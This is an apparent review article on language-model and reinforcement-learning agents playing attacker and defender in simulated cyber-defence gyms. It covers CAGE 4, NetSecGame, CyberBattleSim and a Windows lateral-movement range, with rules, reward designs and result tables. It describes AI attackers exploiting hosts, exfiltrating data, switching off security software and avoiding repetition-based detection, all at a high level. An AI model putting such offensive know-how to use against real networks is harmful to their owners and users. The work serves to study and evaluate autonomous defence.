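# Language-model agents as attackers and defenders in simulated cyber operations

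## The simulated networks and the two kinds of player

Autonomous cyber defence research aims to build software that responds to network intrusions itself instead of raising an alarm and waiting for a person. Most experiments take place in cyber gyms, which are simulated computer networks where an agent repeatedly observes, acts and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The attacker is the red agent, the defender is the blue agent, and green agents stand in for the network's legitimate users. One round of actions is a step, and a complete game of a fixed number of steps is an episode. Every agent follows a policy, a rule that turns its observations into actions. For years, people either wrote policies by hand or used reinforcement learning, which develops them by trial and error, using the reward as feedback. Since 2023, researchers have also put general-purpose language models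 into these games, where the models receive the state of the network as text and return a decision.

Defence researchers built gyms because the alternatives are dangerous or slow. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, point out that a half-trained agent cannot be allowed to practise against live intrusions on a production network. A cyber range, where real or virtual machines run real software, is safe, but each action takes real time. Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026), in *The MAL Simulator*, had a cyber range but trained in a simulator because carrying out actions and collecting data on the range took too long. Another reason for building gyms was that earlier machine-learning systems could classify an attack or detect an intruder but could not choose a countermeasure, as Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023) note in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence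 Environment*. Reinforcement learning might be able to choose one, but it needs an environment to practise in.

The best-known gyms come from the CAGE challenges, public competitions run by the defence research agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States under the name TTCP (The Technical Cooperation Program). All of them use a simulator called CybORG, which also has an emulation mode for checking trained agents on virtual machines. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review of the field, lists the emulation mode as closed source. The first two challenges gave a single blue agent a small office network, and the third used drones. The fourth, CAGE 4, appeared in February 2024 and has a team of five blue agents.

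Microsoft's CyberBattleSim simulator models an attacker who already has a foothold and moves from host to host across a simple graph. Its original version has no interface for a defender, according to Nyberg and colleagues, but later work added one.

Rigaki and colleagues ran early tests of a language-model attacker in NetSecGame, a simulated network security game. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) classify this work as a single-agent simulation, with no team of agents on either side.

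Cyberwheel builds its networks from configuration files that list routers, subnets and hosts. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes agents that train in its simulation and are then tested in virtual machines set up from the same files. In the version of Cyberwheel that Nyberg and colleagues reviewed, the defender (blue) can only add and remove decoy hosts.

### The rules of CAGE 4

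The official rules, TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, set the game in a fictional conflict, in which a country flies patrol drones and a neighbour attacks their base. The network has four parts, which connect over the internet. Two are deployed networks, A and B, each with a restricted zone and an operational zone. The third is the headquarters, which has zones for public access, administration and offices. The fourth is a contractor's network with one zone, from which the drones are controlled. Each episode has a new random layout, with one to six servers and three to ten user machines in each zone, so a defender cannot memorise it.

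Four of the blue agents guard one zone each in the deployed networks, and the fifth guards all three headquarters zones. No blue agent guards the contractor network, where red starts on a random machine. Blue can clear red out of every zone except this one. Red spreads by breaking into more machines. A new red agent can also appear inside a defended zone when a green user opens a phishing email or connects to a compromised service. Each zone holds at most one red agent, which may control many hosts.

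A green agent sits on every host. At each step it works locally, contacts a service on the network, or sleeps. Each time it works or contacts a service, there is a 1% chance that it sets off a false alert. In a sample step from CAGE Challenge's tutorial *Agents*, 29 of 48 green agents were active. At that rate, a false alert goes off every three or four steps, or roughly 145 times in a 500-step episode.

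An episode has three phases. In Phase 1, all zones have the same low priority. In Phase 2A, the mission in deployed network A is active, and the communication policy changes so that Operational Zone A should have no connection to any other zone and Restricted Zone A should connect only to headquarters. In Phase 2B, the mission in network B is active, and the same restrictions apply to its zones. Blue agents receive both the intended policy and the actual state of the firewall, and they can block or allow traffic between zones.

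A blue agent knows very little. An agent with one zone receives a list of 92 numbers per step. One gives the phase, and another 27 identify its zone and show which of nine subnets it currently blocks and which it should block. The next 32 are warning flags, two for each of up to 16 hosts, with one for a suspicious process and one for a suspicious connection. The last 32 are messages from the other four blue agents, eight bits each. The headquarters agent has three zones and receives 210 numbers. A flag appears only at the step when the event happens, so an agent that does not keep its own record of alerts loses them.

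The rules let the players decide what the eight bits mean. Castro and colleagues use five to mark the zones where suspicious activity seems to originate, two to show how badly the sender's own zone is compromised, and one to show whether the sender is busy. It is doubtful that such messages help. In *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues trained teams with three message designs and found no lasting gain over sending no messages; a two-bit design did worse.

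These are the main actions and the number of steps each one takes:

| Side | Action | Steps | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Monitor | 1 | Reports new alerts; runs automatically |
| Blue | Analyse | 2 | Looks for malicious files on one host |
| Blue | Deploy decoy | 2 | Starts a fake service; any contact with it is a sure sign of red |
| Blue | Remove | 3 | Stops malicious processes on one host |
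| Blue | Restore | 5 | Resets a host to a clean state and takes it out of service meanwhile |
| Blue | Block or allow traffic | 1 | Changes the firewall between two zones |
| Red | Discover hosts | 1 | Finds machines in a subnet |
| Red | Scan, fast or quiet | 1 or 3 | Finds services on a host; raises an alert 75% or 25% of the time |
| Red | Exploit | 4 | Gains user-level access, if it succeeds |
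| Red | Escalate | 2 | Turns user-level access into root, meaning full control |
| Red | Degrade | 2 | With root, makes the work of users on that host fail more often |
| Red | Impact | 2 | Stops an operational service |

No agent can cancel an action once it has begun, so a long action is a disadvantage in itself. Red's actions form a kill chain, the ordered stages of an attack from discovery to impact. Red needs at least nine steps to reach impact on a host it has already discovered: one to scan, four to exploit, two to escalate and two for the impact itself. A blue agent that analyses a host and then restores it needs seven steps. This leaves blue little time to spare, especially as the first alert may not come until the exploit is under way.

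The red agent in the official evaluation is a scripted attacker with fixed transition probabilities. It keeps a state for every host it knows (discovered, scanned, user access or root), picks a host, and draws an action from the table row for that state. In the table printed by Rice and colleagues, if the host is scanned and in a subnet that red has not yet mapped, the script attempts an exploit half the time and otherwise looks for more hosts or checks for decoys. Once it has root on such a host, it continues discovery half the time and chooses impact and degrade a quarter of the time each. The probabilities don't depend on what blue does, though blue's actions may make red lose a host and have to start on it again.

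### What blue pays for

Blue starts at zero and can only lose points. TTCP lists three kinds of penalty: a user's local work fails, a user cannot reach a service, or red carries out an impact. Most penalties are between one and three points, but while the mission in network A is active, blue loses 10 points for each local work failure or impact in Operational Zone A. The same penalties apply in Operational Zone B during its mission. Some losses are beyond blue's control. Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, put blue's average loss to red in the undefended contractor network at about 60 points per episode.

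Blue loses the same number of points when a user cannot work, whether the cause is red degrading the machine, blue restoring it, or a firewall rule blocking legitimate traffic. Blue therefore loses points for needless defensive actions even when no attacker is nearby. CybORG also deducts one further point for every Restore, a penalty missing from the published reward tables.

A hypothetical turn shows how these rules interact. During Phase 2A, the blue agent in Operational Zone A receives a suspicious-process flag for one user machine. Either red has broken in or a green user has set off a false alert.

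Analyse takes two steps and carries no point penalty. If the alert was false, the agent has lost only time. If it was real, red now has user-level access and needs just two steps to escalate to root, so red may have root by the time the result arrives. Remove takes three steps and lets the user keep working, but it fails once red has root, according to the action list in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025). An agent that uses Remove immediately is relying on red to turn to another host first. The scripted attacker often does, since it spreads its actions over all the hosts it knows.

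Restore always removes red, but it occupies the agent for five steps. During that time the machine is down and the agent can't respond to alerts elsewhere in the zone. If the user attempts local work twice during the outage, blue loses 20 points, as much as it would from two successful impacts in the same zone, and gains nothing if the alert was false. In Phase 1, blue would lose two points from the same outage. The best response therefore depends on how likely the alert is to be real, how far red has got, and which phase is running, and the agent directly observes only the phase.

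### The decision process, and how PPO trains a policy

A game of this sort is formally a partially observable Markov decision process, which King and colleagues define as a tuple ⟨S, A, O, R, T, φ, p⟩. S is the set of states the network can be in, and p gives the probability of each starting state. A is the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking that action. The process is partially observable because the agent never receives the state s, only an observation φ(s) from the set O. Two different states, such as a false alert and a real break-in, can produce the same observation, so a good policy may need the history of observations as well as the latest one. With five blue agents, the process becomes decentralised, meaning that each agent has its own observations and actions, while all five share a single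 reward.

Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(T−1) r_(T−1) ]

Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the length of the episode (500 in CAGE 4), and E is the average over all the randomness in the layout, the users, and red's and blue's choices. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Singh and colleagues use 0.99, as do Rigoni and colleagues, who also tried 0.6 and 0.9. At 0.99, a penalty 100 steps ahead carries about 37% of its full weight. The official score is the undiscounted total reward averaged over 100 episodes, so even a policy trained in this gym optimises something slightly different from the leaderboard score.

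Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains most of the reinforcement-learning agents discussed here. It uses two neural networks. The actor turns an observation into a probability for each action, and the critic predicts how much discounted reward is still to come. The actor plays a batch of episodes, sampling its actions from those probabilities so that it sometimes tries unlikely ones. For each action taken, the algorithm estimates an advantage A, which is how much better or worse the outcome was than the critic predicted. It then adjusts the actor to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Because a batch is a noisy sample, a large adjustment based on one lucky batch can ruin a policy. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ of each action's new probability to its old one and maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A), where "clip" holds ρ inside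 a narrow band around 1. Once ρ passes the edge of the band in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not increase this average. The adjusted actor then plays a new batch, and the process repeats many times.

Rigoni and colleagues compared PPO with two other families of training algorithm in CAGE 4, and PPO consistently performed best. They suspect that its random sampling explores a noisy, partly hidden network better. Their trained agents were still far from expert, and often chose Analyse for hosts on which red already had root access, when only Restore would have helped.

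### KEEP and H-MARL Expert

Two trained CAGE 4 defenders have public code, and nearly every later comparison uses one or both.

KEEP comes from the security company Cybermonic, and King and colleagues describe its design without using the name KEEP. It receives the network as a graph, whereas most trained defenders receive a fixed list of numbers in which the seventh position always means the seventh host. Hosts, files, connections and subnets are nodes, and edges show what belongs to or communicates with what. A graph neural network computes a summary of each node from its own features and those of its neighbours, and combines it with a summary of the whole graph. The actor then scores every available action on every node, so a network with more hosts yields more scores from the same trained weights. Five copies, one per blue agent, learned separately with PPO. KEEP finished fifth in the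 competition with a leaderboard score of −193.68, the best of any entry that did not rely on hand-written heuristics.

In H-MARL Expert, by Singh and colleagues, each blue agent has a master policy that picks the kind of task and sub-policies that pick the concrete action and host. The sub-policies were trained with PPO, while the master policy is a hand-written rule. If a host shows signs of compromise, the master policy calls the Recover sub-policy, which chooses between Remove and Restore. Otherwise it calls the Investigate sub-policy. Singh and colleagues also improved the agent's observations, which keep alerts until the agent has dealt with them and rank the evidence on each host, with root-level malicious files first, user-level files next and contact with a decoy last. H-MARL Expert's published score is −129.53.

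To test how much of H-MARL Expert's performance comes from learning, Singh and colleagues built a variant called H-MARL Meta, which kept the trained sub-policies but replaced the hand-written rule with a master trained by PPO. It scored −181.62, no better than ordinary PPO without any hierarchy, so about 50 points of H-MARL Expert's lead come from a one-line rule written by humans. When the researchers added a third sub-policy for blocking traffic, for which no simple rule was available, the Expert version became unstable and the learned master did better. Still, the strongest reference defender in this gym relies partly on a hand-written rule, which matters when comparing "language models" with "reinforcement learning" there.

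### Three ways for a language model to play

The most direct way to use a language model as a player is to let it choose every action. Castro and colleagues built an adapter for CAGE 4 that turns the blue agent's observation at each step into a short text: the agent's name, the mission phase, the last action and whether it succeeded, messages from the other agents, and a list of suspicious events. A fixed prompt describes the task, the available actions and the answer format, and gives examples. The model returns one action and a reason for it. If the adapter cannot parse the answer, the agent sleeps for that step. Each call contains only the fixed prompt and the current observation, so the model has no record of the game so far apart from its last action. The prompt tells the model it is a security expert defending a network and doesn't mention the simulation or the reward, because Castro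 and colleagues wanted to study realistic incident response, not maximise the score.

This design calls the model at every step for every agent, and an episode has 500 steps. Castro and colleagues found that a small commercial model took about 150 times as long as a trained policy to make a decision, which is one reason to give the model a smaller role.

In the second design, the language model is a planner. It sets a goal, such as securing a particular host or reaching a particular server, and an executor chooses the actions to achieve it. The executor can be a script, a second language model or a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A system that uses a trained policy as its executor is a hybrid agent. H-MARL Expert divides the work similarly, but with a hand-written rule in place of the language model. This division makes results harder to attribute, because a sound plan with a poor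 executor can get the same score as a poor plan with a competent one.

In the third design, the model writes a program before the first step, and the program then plays without the model. Such a program can be short. CAGE 4's scripted attacker, for example, is defined by a table of probabilities with one row per host state. A model that writes a new table or set of rules can read the results of a few games and revise its work. Play runs at the speed of ordinary code, and people can read the finished strategy line by line. However, the program can adapt during a game only in ways already written into it.

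### What each player brings

A reinforcement-learning agent brings practice in this one simulator. Training exposes it to the actual reward values, the actual rate of false alerts and, usually, the same attacker it will meet in the evaluation. It holds what it learns in its weights rather than in written instructions, and it may also have learned to rely on incidental features of the simulator. King and colleagues demonstrated this in CAGE 2, the earlier single-defender challenge, by making scripted attackers do nothing on half their turns, which should make them easier to beat. In the worst case, the loss of the defender that had won the competition grew by 1,982%. That agent works by guessing which of two known attackers it faces, and the slowed attacker led it to guess wrong. In another test, they shuffled the order of the hosts in the network. One of their own models, which depends on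 a fixed host order, fell to about the level of random play, although it had held up well against the slowed attackers. The scores of their two versions that do not depend on host order changed by less than 2%. King and colleagues were arguing for agents that carry over to new networks, so they had reason to look for such failures, but the failures are real and occurred in agents that scored well under the standard conditions.

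A language model has general knowledge from its training text, which covers phishing, privilege escalation and incident response in many kinds of networks. It can also state a reason for each choice, which a trained policy cannot. In most of these experiments the model is frozen, meaning that nobody changes its weights for the task, and it has never played the game. Castro and colleagues say that the general knowledge, the stated reasons and the reduced need for training address known weaknesses of reinforcement learning.

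General knowledge can also mislead a language model, because common words can have special meanings in the simulator. When Castro and colleagues left the Remove action undefined in the prompt, the model interpreted it as disconnecting the host from the network. Defining the action in the prompt can correct this error. It is much harder to convey in a prompt that the penalty for a Restore is ten times as large in one zone as in the next, or that most alerts in a quiet zone are false. A trained policy has learned such facts from the reward over thousands of episodes.

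## Language-model attackers facing no defender or a scripted one

In the first experiments with language models in network games, the model attacked a network with either no defender or a defender that followed fixed rules. In *Out of the Cage*, Rigaki, Lukáš and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, without training either for the task. They also built the simulator, NetSecGame, and trained reinforcement-learning agents in it for comparison.

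### Stealing data in NetSecGame

The attacker starts with control of one office machine and of a server on the internet. It wins by finding a particular item of data inside the network and sending it to that server. It can take five kinds of action: scan a network for hosts, find the services on a host, exploit a service to take over its host, search a controlled host for data, and exfiltrate data (copy it out). Winning takes at least five steps. After each action the attacker receives a list of everything it has found and every host it controls, but no list of valid next actions. It loses one point for each step, gains 100 for success, and loses 50 if it is detected, which ends the game.

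Rigaki and colleagues used a "small" network with five servers and one office machine and a "full" one with five office machines. When language models played, the addresses, the location of the data and the goal changed in every game.

The main prompt design was ReAct, which alternates reasoning with action and calls the model twice per step. In the first call, the model receives the rules and the current state, and has to list the known objects and what it could do with each. In the second, it also receives its own answer, an example of each action and a list of recent actions, and has to give the best next action. The list marks an action as useful if it changed the state. Nothing carries over from one game to the next.

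In the small network, with no defender and a limit of 60 steps, GPT-4 won all 30 games with this design and GPT-3.5 won a third. With a single prompt that asked for an action directly, GPT-3.5 kept repeating itself and won none. GPT-4 won every game it finished with that prompt, but it needed more steps than with the first design.

The trained opponent in the comparison was a tabular Q-learning agent. It keeps a table with an entry for each combination of state and action, and after every move it updates its estimate of the reward still to come. It trained for 50,000 episodes. These are the win rates with a limit of 60 steps:

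| Attacker | Small, no defender | Small, defender | Full, no defender | Full, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 13% | 3% | 19% | 2% |
| Random actions without repeats | 55% | 16% | 41% | 10% |
| Q-learning | 67% | 78% | 59% | 71% |
| GPT-4 with ReAct | 100% | 83% | 100% | 50% |

Without a defender, GPT-4 easily beat the trained Q-learning agent. This was a low standard, because an attacker that picked actions at random and avoided repeats won more than half its games in the small network, and tabular Q-learning is a much simpler method than PPO. But the Q-learning agent had an easier task. Its table could not handle new addresses in every game, so the researchers kept the addresses fixed, as Rigaki, Catania and Garcia (2024) explain in a follow-up paper, *Hackphyr*.

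Eight human experts also played the small network without a defender in 22 informal sessions, averaging 17.7 moves. GPT-4's average return works out to about 17.

Adding a defender changes the order in the full network. The defender sees every action but checks only for repetition. It counts three things: actions of the same type within a short window; repeats of the same exploit, data search or exfiltration over the whole game; and consecutive scans. Crossing a threshold can trigger detection, which ends the game. Until then, the defender does not change the network.

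The Q-learning agent did better against this defender than with no defender. Rigaki and colleagues think the penalty for detection taught it to stop repeating actions, which was useful apart from avoiding detection. GPT-4's prompt did not mention a defender, and the model sometimes scanned one host after another, which is the pattern the defender looks for. In the full network, the defender caught GPT-4 in 43% of games, against 25% for the Q-learning agent, which had trained against the same detection rule for thousands of games.

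### What fine-tuning changed

GPT-4 ran in the cloud, and a company testing its own defences may not want to send details of its network to an outside server. Rigaki and colleagues therefore created Hackphyr by fine-tuning Zephyr-7b-β, an open model with seven billion parameters that runs on a single graphics card. This further training used 1,641 questions and answers about the task. Most were about understanding the game's state and rules, 450 asked for valid, correctly formatted actions, and 113 were good moves taken from GPT-4's games in the small network.

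With no defender and up to 100 steps per game, Zephyr without fine-tuning won 30% of games in the small network and 24% in the full one, fewer than the 41% and 31% won by choosing actions at random. Hackphyr, the fine-tuned version, won 94% and 89%. With the defender present, Hackphyr's win rates fell to 60% and 44%, compared with 83% and 53% for GPT-4.

The researchers left out one part of the training data at a time and tested each resulting model in the full network. The model trained without GPT-4's 113 moves won no games, even though it made far fewer invalid actions than the original Zephyr. Leaving out the 450 examples of valid actions did less damage, and that model still won 85% of games with no defender. Zephyr could learn the rules from the other examples, but it needed GPT-4's moves to learn which legal moves were worth making, and about a hundred were enough. Hackphyr should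 therefore count as a trained player, although it had very little training compared with 50,000 episodes.

A third network tested whether Hackphyr had just memorised the small one. This larger network has two server subnets, and the attacker must take over a machine in the first to reach the second, so a win takes at least eight steps. With no defender, GPT-4 won 82% of games, Hackphyr 50% and GPT-3.5 10%. Random actions won 5%, but the Q-learning agent won none, probably because it reached the goal too rarely during training to learn from it. With the defender, GPT-4 fell to 36% and Hackphyr to 23%.

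When Hackphyr lost, it was often because it kept searching for services and never moved on to an exploit, according to *AI Attackers in Your Pocket* (2025), the Stratosphere IPS research group's own summary of the work.

### Capturing machines in CyberBattleSim

In CyberBattleSim, the attacker tries to take over as many machines as it can. Rigaki and colleagues ran GPT-4 on its "chain" network, where the attacker has to take over ten machines in sequence. GPT-4 won all ten runs in an average of 31 steps. A deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network, also won every time after training for only 50 episodes. It averaged 22.3 steps, close to the minimum of 22.

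GPT-4 received no additional training, but the researchers in effect adjusted its prompt to suit this network. In early runs it stopped searching with one machine left to find, so they falsely stated in the prompt that the network contained more than 20 computers.

Zhang, Côté and colleagues (2025), in *DefenderBench*, turned CyberBattleSim into a text game so that they could compare many models. At each step the model receives the part of the network it has discovered as structured text, with the results of its earlier actions. It can exploit a weakness on a machine it holds, exploit one on another machine, or connect to a machine with leaked credentials. A game lasts up to 100 steps, and the score is the share of machines captured, including the one where the attacker starts. The first network is a chain of 12 machines, and the second, ToyCTF, has a less regular layout. The only baseline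 is an agent that acts at random. These are the averages over five runs:

| Model | Chain | ToyCTF |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking mode | 100% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 90% | 47% |
| o3 | 83% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67% | 67% |
| o4-mini | 67% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 50% |
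| o1-mini; GPT-4.1-mini | 50% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22% | 19% |
| *Random actions* | *19%* | *22%* |
| GPT-3.5; o1-preview; GPT-4.1-nano | 17% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 1B; Phi-3.5-mini | 8% | 17% |

Four models captured the whole chain in every run, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the same in ToyCTF, taking 75 steps on average. Llama 3.3 was the fastest of the four on the chain, at 26.5 steps, but captured only a third of ToyCTF. A model can do well on a chain by repeating what has just worked, which seems to explain much of the high scores there.

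Extra reasoning had mixed effects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse in ToyCTF with its thinking mode on. When Zhang and colleagues had models think step by step before each action, GPT-4o's average over the two networks rose from 56% to 73%, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 61% to 45%. All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their low scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

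### Why an untrained model can keep up

The networks are small. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Lukáš, Shin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a NetSecGame network of 11 hosts has nearly 10¹⁸ possible states, far too many to store in a table. But each state can be described in a few lines of text, and the language model has to get only five to eight decisions right.

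The names of the actions also help a language model. A Q-learning agent treats "ExfiltrateData" as an arbitrary symbol and loses one point for every action until it happens to complete the entire sequence. A language model receives the goal in words and can work out from the names that it must find data before it can copy any out. The order of the steps is also familiar to it, since public descriptions of real intrusions follow the same order. Rigaki and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed a network scan with a search for services 93% of the time, and a successful exploit with a search for data 99% of the time.

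It is hard to tell from a win rate whether this is reasoning or recall. One could test this by replacing the action names with meaningless labels and measuring how far the model's score falls, but neither of the NetSecGame papers that use GPT-4 reports such a test.

Lukáš and colleagues ran a related test with no active defender. They trained attackers on five versions of a network and tested them on a sixth that differed only in its addresses. This change broke agents whose policies depended on particular addresses. Agents that used the open language model gpt-oss-120b without further training had the highest success rate, although they sometimes got stuck repeating invalid actions. A Q-learning agent also transferred much better than the address-dependent agents once hand-written rules replaced each address with a description of the host, such as a machine with a certain port open. So some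 of the language model's advantage comes from identifying hosts by type instead of address, which a designer can also build into a trained agent.

### From named actions to real commands

In a gym, an exploit is a single named action, and in the NetSecGame scenarios a valid action always succeeds. For *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) instead built a cyber range of Windows machines, where the model had to issue working commands. The task was lateral movement, spreading from one compromised machine to others. The attacker had to gain higher privileges, reach a protected file and remove its traces. The first scenario has nine stages, and the second has ten and requires more moves between machines.

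Mamun and colleagues compared three levels of guidance. In one, a human expert supplied a fixed list of tasks with a test of success for each. In another, the model received background information about the network and wrote its own list. With full autonomy, it had only the objective and whatever it could discover from its first machine. A separate instance of the same model judged whether each task had succeeded. The table gives tasks completed out of tasks listed:

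| Model | First: expert's plan | First: own plan | First: full autonomy | Second: expert's plan | Second: own plan | Second: full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9/9 | 10/20 | 16/20 | 6/10 | 4/20 | 10/20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9/9 | 19/20 | 5/20 | 6/10 | 8/20 | 7/20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9/9 | 6/13 | 2/10 | 5/10 | 2/15 | 3/16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3/9 | 5/9 | 4/11 | 4/10 | 2/11 | 3/11 |
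| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 1/9 | 2/10 | – | – | – | – |

These are the best runs from several attempts, so a typical run would do worse. The fractions are also hard to compare across columns, because a model that wrote its own task list chose how many tasks to include. They can be misleading, too. With its own plan, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 19 of 20 tasks and failed to obtain administrator credentials, but it still read the protected file by finding another way in.

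The expert's plan clearly helped the three strongest models in the first scenario. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished in 17 minutes, while its fully autonomous run took more than three hours and left four of its own tasks undone. In the second scenario, no model got past six of the ten stages even with the expert's plan. Models did not consistently do better with a plan they wrote themselves than with full autonomy.

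Many failures happened while models were carrying out their plans. Models wrote commands that the system could not parse, retried failed steps with trivial changes, or acted as if they had credentials they had never obtained. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 29 minutes searching unsuccessfully for credentials, then tried an old password on a new machine, which also failed. Mamun and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is often executing and checking the steps, more than thinking of them. A gym does most of the executing and checking for the model, which is a reason to expect gym scores to be high.

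### What a fixed opponent cannot test

In NetSecGame, no action can remove anything from the attacker's list of discoveries and controlled hosts. Unless it is detected, the attacker never suffers a setback, so a sensible initial plan stays sensible throughout the game. In CAGE 4, the defender can take back a host with Restore or block a route, so the attacker needs to notice the loss and change its plan. The NetSecGame win rates don't measure whether GPT-4 could do that.

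These results are also limited evidence of how well either kind of player handles an opponent. GPT-4's fall from 100% to 50% in the full network is weak evidence that it reasons poorly about a defender, because the prompt never mentioned one. The Q-learning agent's success is evidence that it can learn a fixed rule from many games, but it might well lose that advantage against a defender that changed its thresholds. CyberBattleSim's built-in defender would not be an adequate test, since it follows fixed probabilities and cannot learn, as *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) points out. The test requires an opponent that responds to the attacker's actions, such as a trained defender or another language model.

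Mamun and colleagues' Windows network had security software for the attacker to switch off, but nobody watching for intruders. The researchers leave measuring how easily ordinary monitoring would detect their agents to future work. Some successful runs included several failed attempts at a single task, and on a monitored network those failures could have revealed the attacker.

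## Language models against reinforcement learning as defenders in CAGE 4

Defending in CAGE 4 is harder than attacking in NetSecGame, because a defender can lose control that it has already regained. Castro and colleagues compared language models with KEEP as defenders. They know of no earlier attempt to do this with a team of defenders. KEEP did much better than the language models, although the two operated under very different conditions.

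### The adapter and the eight-bit messages

At each step, the adapter gives the model a short text in place of CybORG's list of numbers. For the headquarters agent, the text might show that the agent's last action, placing a decoy on an office server, is still in progress, and list a suspicious connection on an office machine. The model might reply with the action Analyse, the name of the machine and a sentence of explanation. The adapter then passes the action to CybORG.

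Castro and colleagues designed a format for the eight-bit messages that blue agents send each other. The first five bits stand for the networks of blue agents 0 to 4. The next two give the level of compromise in the sender's own network: 00 for none, 01 for a scan or remote exploit, 10 for user-level access and 11 for administrator access. The last bit is 1 if the sender is waiting for an action to finish.

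Suppose agent 2 broadcasts 01000101. The second bit is 1, which means agent 2 has detected malicious activity coming from agent 1's network. The sixth and seventh bits, 10, mean that an attacker has user-level access to a host in agent 2's own network, and the final 1 means that agent 2 is busy. Agent 1 has a reason to look for an intruder it may have missed, and the other agents know that agent 2 can't respond immediately.

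The message format has no bit for the contractor network, where red starts, because no blue agent guards it. An agent can therefore report that it is under attack, but not that the attack came from that network. The language models also received the messages as raw bits and sometimes attributed a message to the wrong agent. The adapter could have avoided some of these errors by translating the messages into words, as it did with the alerts.

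### The prompt trials

Before the main experiments, Castro and colleagues tried three prompts. One language model played alongside four of CAGE 4's default defenders, against the standard scripted attacker. The first prompt contained only the task and the answer format. The second added examples of correct answers, and the third also gave the model the role of a cybersecurity expert. The average rewards were:

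| Model | Instructions only | With examples | With examples and a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −4,620 | −4,349.5 | −4,307 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −2,888 | −3,219 | −3,810 |
| o1-mini | −3,890.5 | −3,243.5 | −3,022 |

Castro and colleagues chose the third prompt for the rest of the study. It worked best for GPT-3.5 Turbo and o1-mini, but GPT-4o-mini lost 922 more points with it than with the bare instructions. Averaged over the three models, the second prompt did slightly better than the third. The choice matters because the main comparison with KEEP used GPT-4o-mini, which did worst with the chosen prompt.

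Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each experiment had only two episodes and the researchers set the models' temperature to 1, which makes their answers vary between runs.

### Teams, attackers and scores

The main experiments used four kinds of blue team. In the first, all five agents did nothing, which gave a baseline with no defence. In the second, the same language model controlled all five agents, with separate calls for each. The third had five KEEP agents, which Castro and colleagues trained themselves because Cybermonic's published version does not use messages. In the fourth, a language model guarded the three headquarters zones and four KEEP agents guarded the zones in the deployed networks.

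Besides the standard attacker, the researchers used four scripted variants written by Singh and colleagues. One scans quickly and noisily, another scans slowly and quietly, a third prioritizes impact, and the fourth prioritizes degrading services.

Across these attackers, the KEEP team averaged −493 with a standard deviation of 95.9. The team of five GPT-4o-mini agents averaged −2,547 with a standard deviation of 498.8, so it lost about five times as many points. The gap is about four times the larger standard deviation, so chance is unlikely to explain it. However, each condition had only two episodes, while the official evaluation uses 100, and Rice and colleagues have audited defects in the CAGE 4 score.

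KEEP's score is also well below the −193.68 that Cybermonic's version achieved on the official leaderboard. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the agents were trained separately and faced different attackers. If anything, the language models lost to a KEEP team that was performing below its best.

The choice of attacker made little difference to KEEP. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better against the quiet attacker than against the others, even though the quiet attacker is designed to avoid detection. A quiet scan takes three steps instead of one, so the slower attack may have helped the defender. Fewer alerts also give a defender that tends to overreact fewer chances to do so. With only two episodes, though, the difference could be due to chance.

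In the mixed teams, o3-mini earned the highest reward, followed by o1-mini, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The two best models were also the slowest. Castro and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini, the fastest, for the all-model team because it best balanced reward and running time. The main comparison therefore used the third-best of four models, all picked with speed and cost in mind. The ranking is only a rough guide, since KEEP agents guarded both operational zones, where the ten-point penalties occur.

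A run with five KEEP agents took 45.2 seconds on average, not counting the time needed to train KEEP. A run with five GPT-4o-mini agents took 4,704.6 seconds, or about 78 minutes, which is 104 times as long. In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) cite this kind of delay, along with doubts about trusting a language model on a live network, as reasons to use one only while training a defender. The delay is a serious problem for research, where a proper evaluation needs hundreds of episodes. It may matter less in a real incident, because the GPT-4o-mini time works out to one or two seconds per decision, and restoring a real machine takes much longer.

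### When defending was worse than doing nothing

Against the attacker that prioritizes impact, the GPT-4o-mini team scored worse than the team that took no action all game. Castro and colleagues attribute this to the reward. This attacker concentrates on gaining high privileges on a few machines and then attacking services from them, so most users can keep working. An undefended network therefore loses few points, even though the intruder fully controls parts of it.

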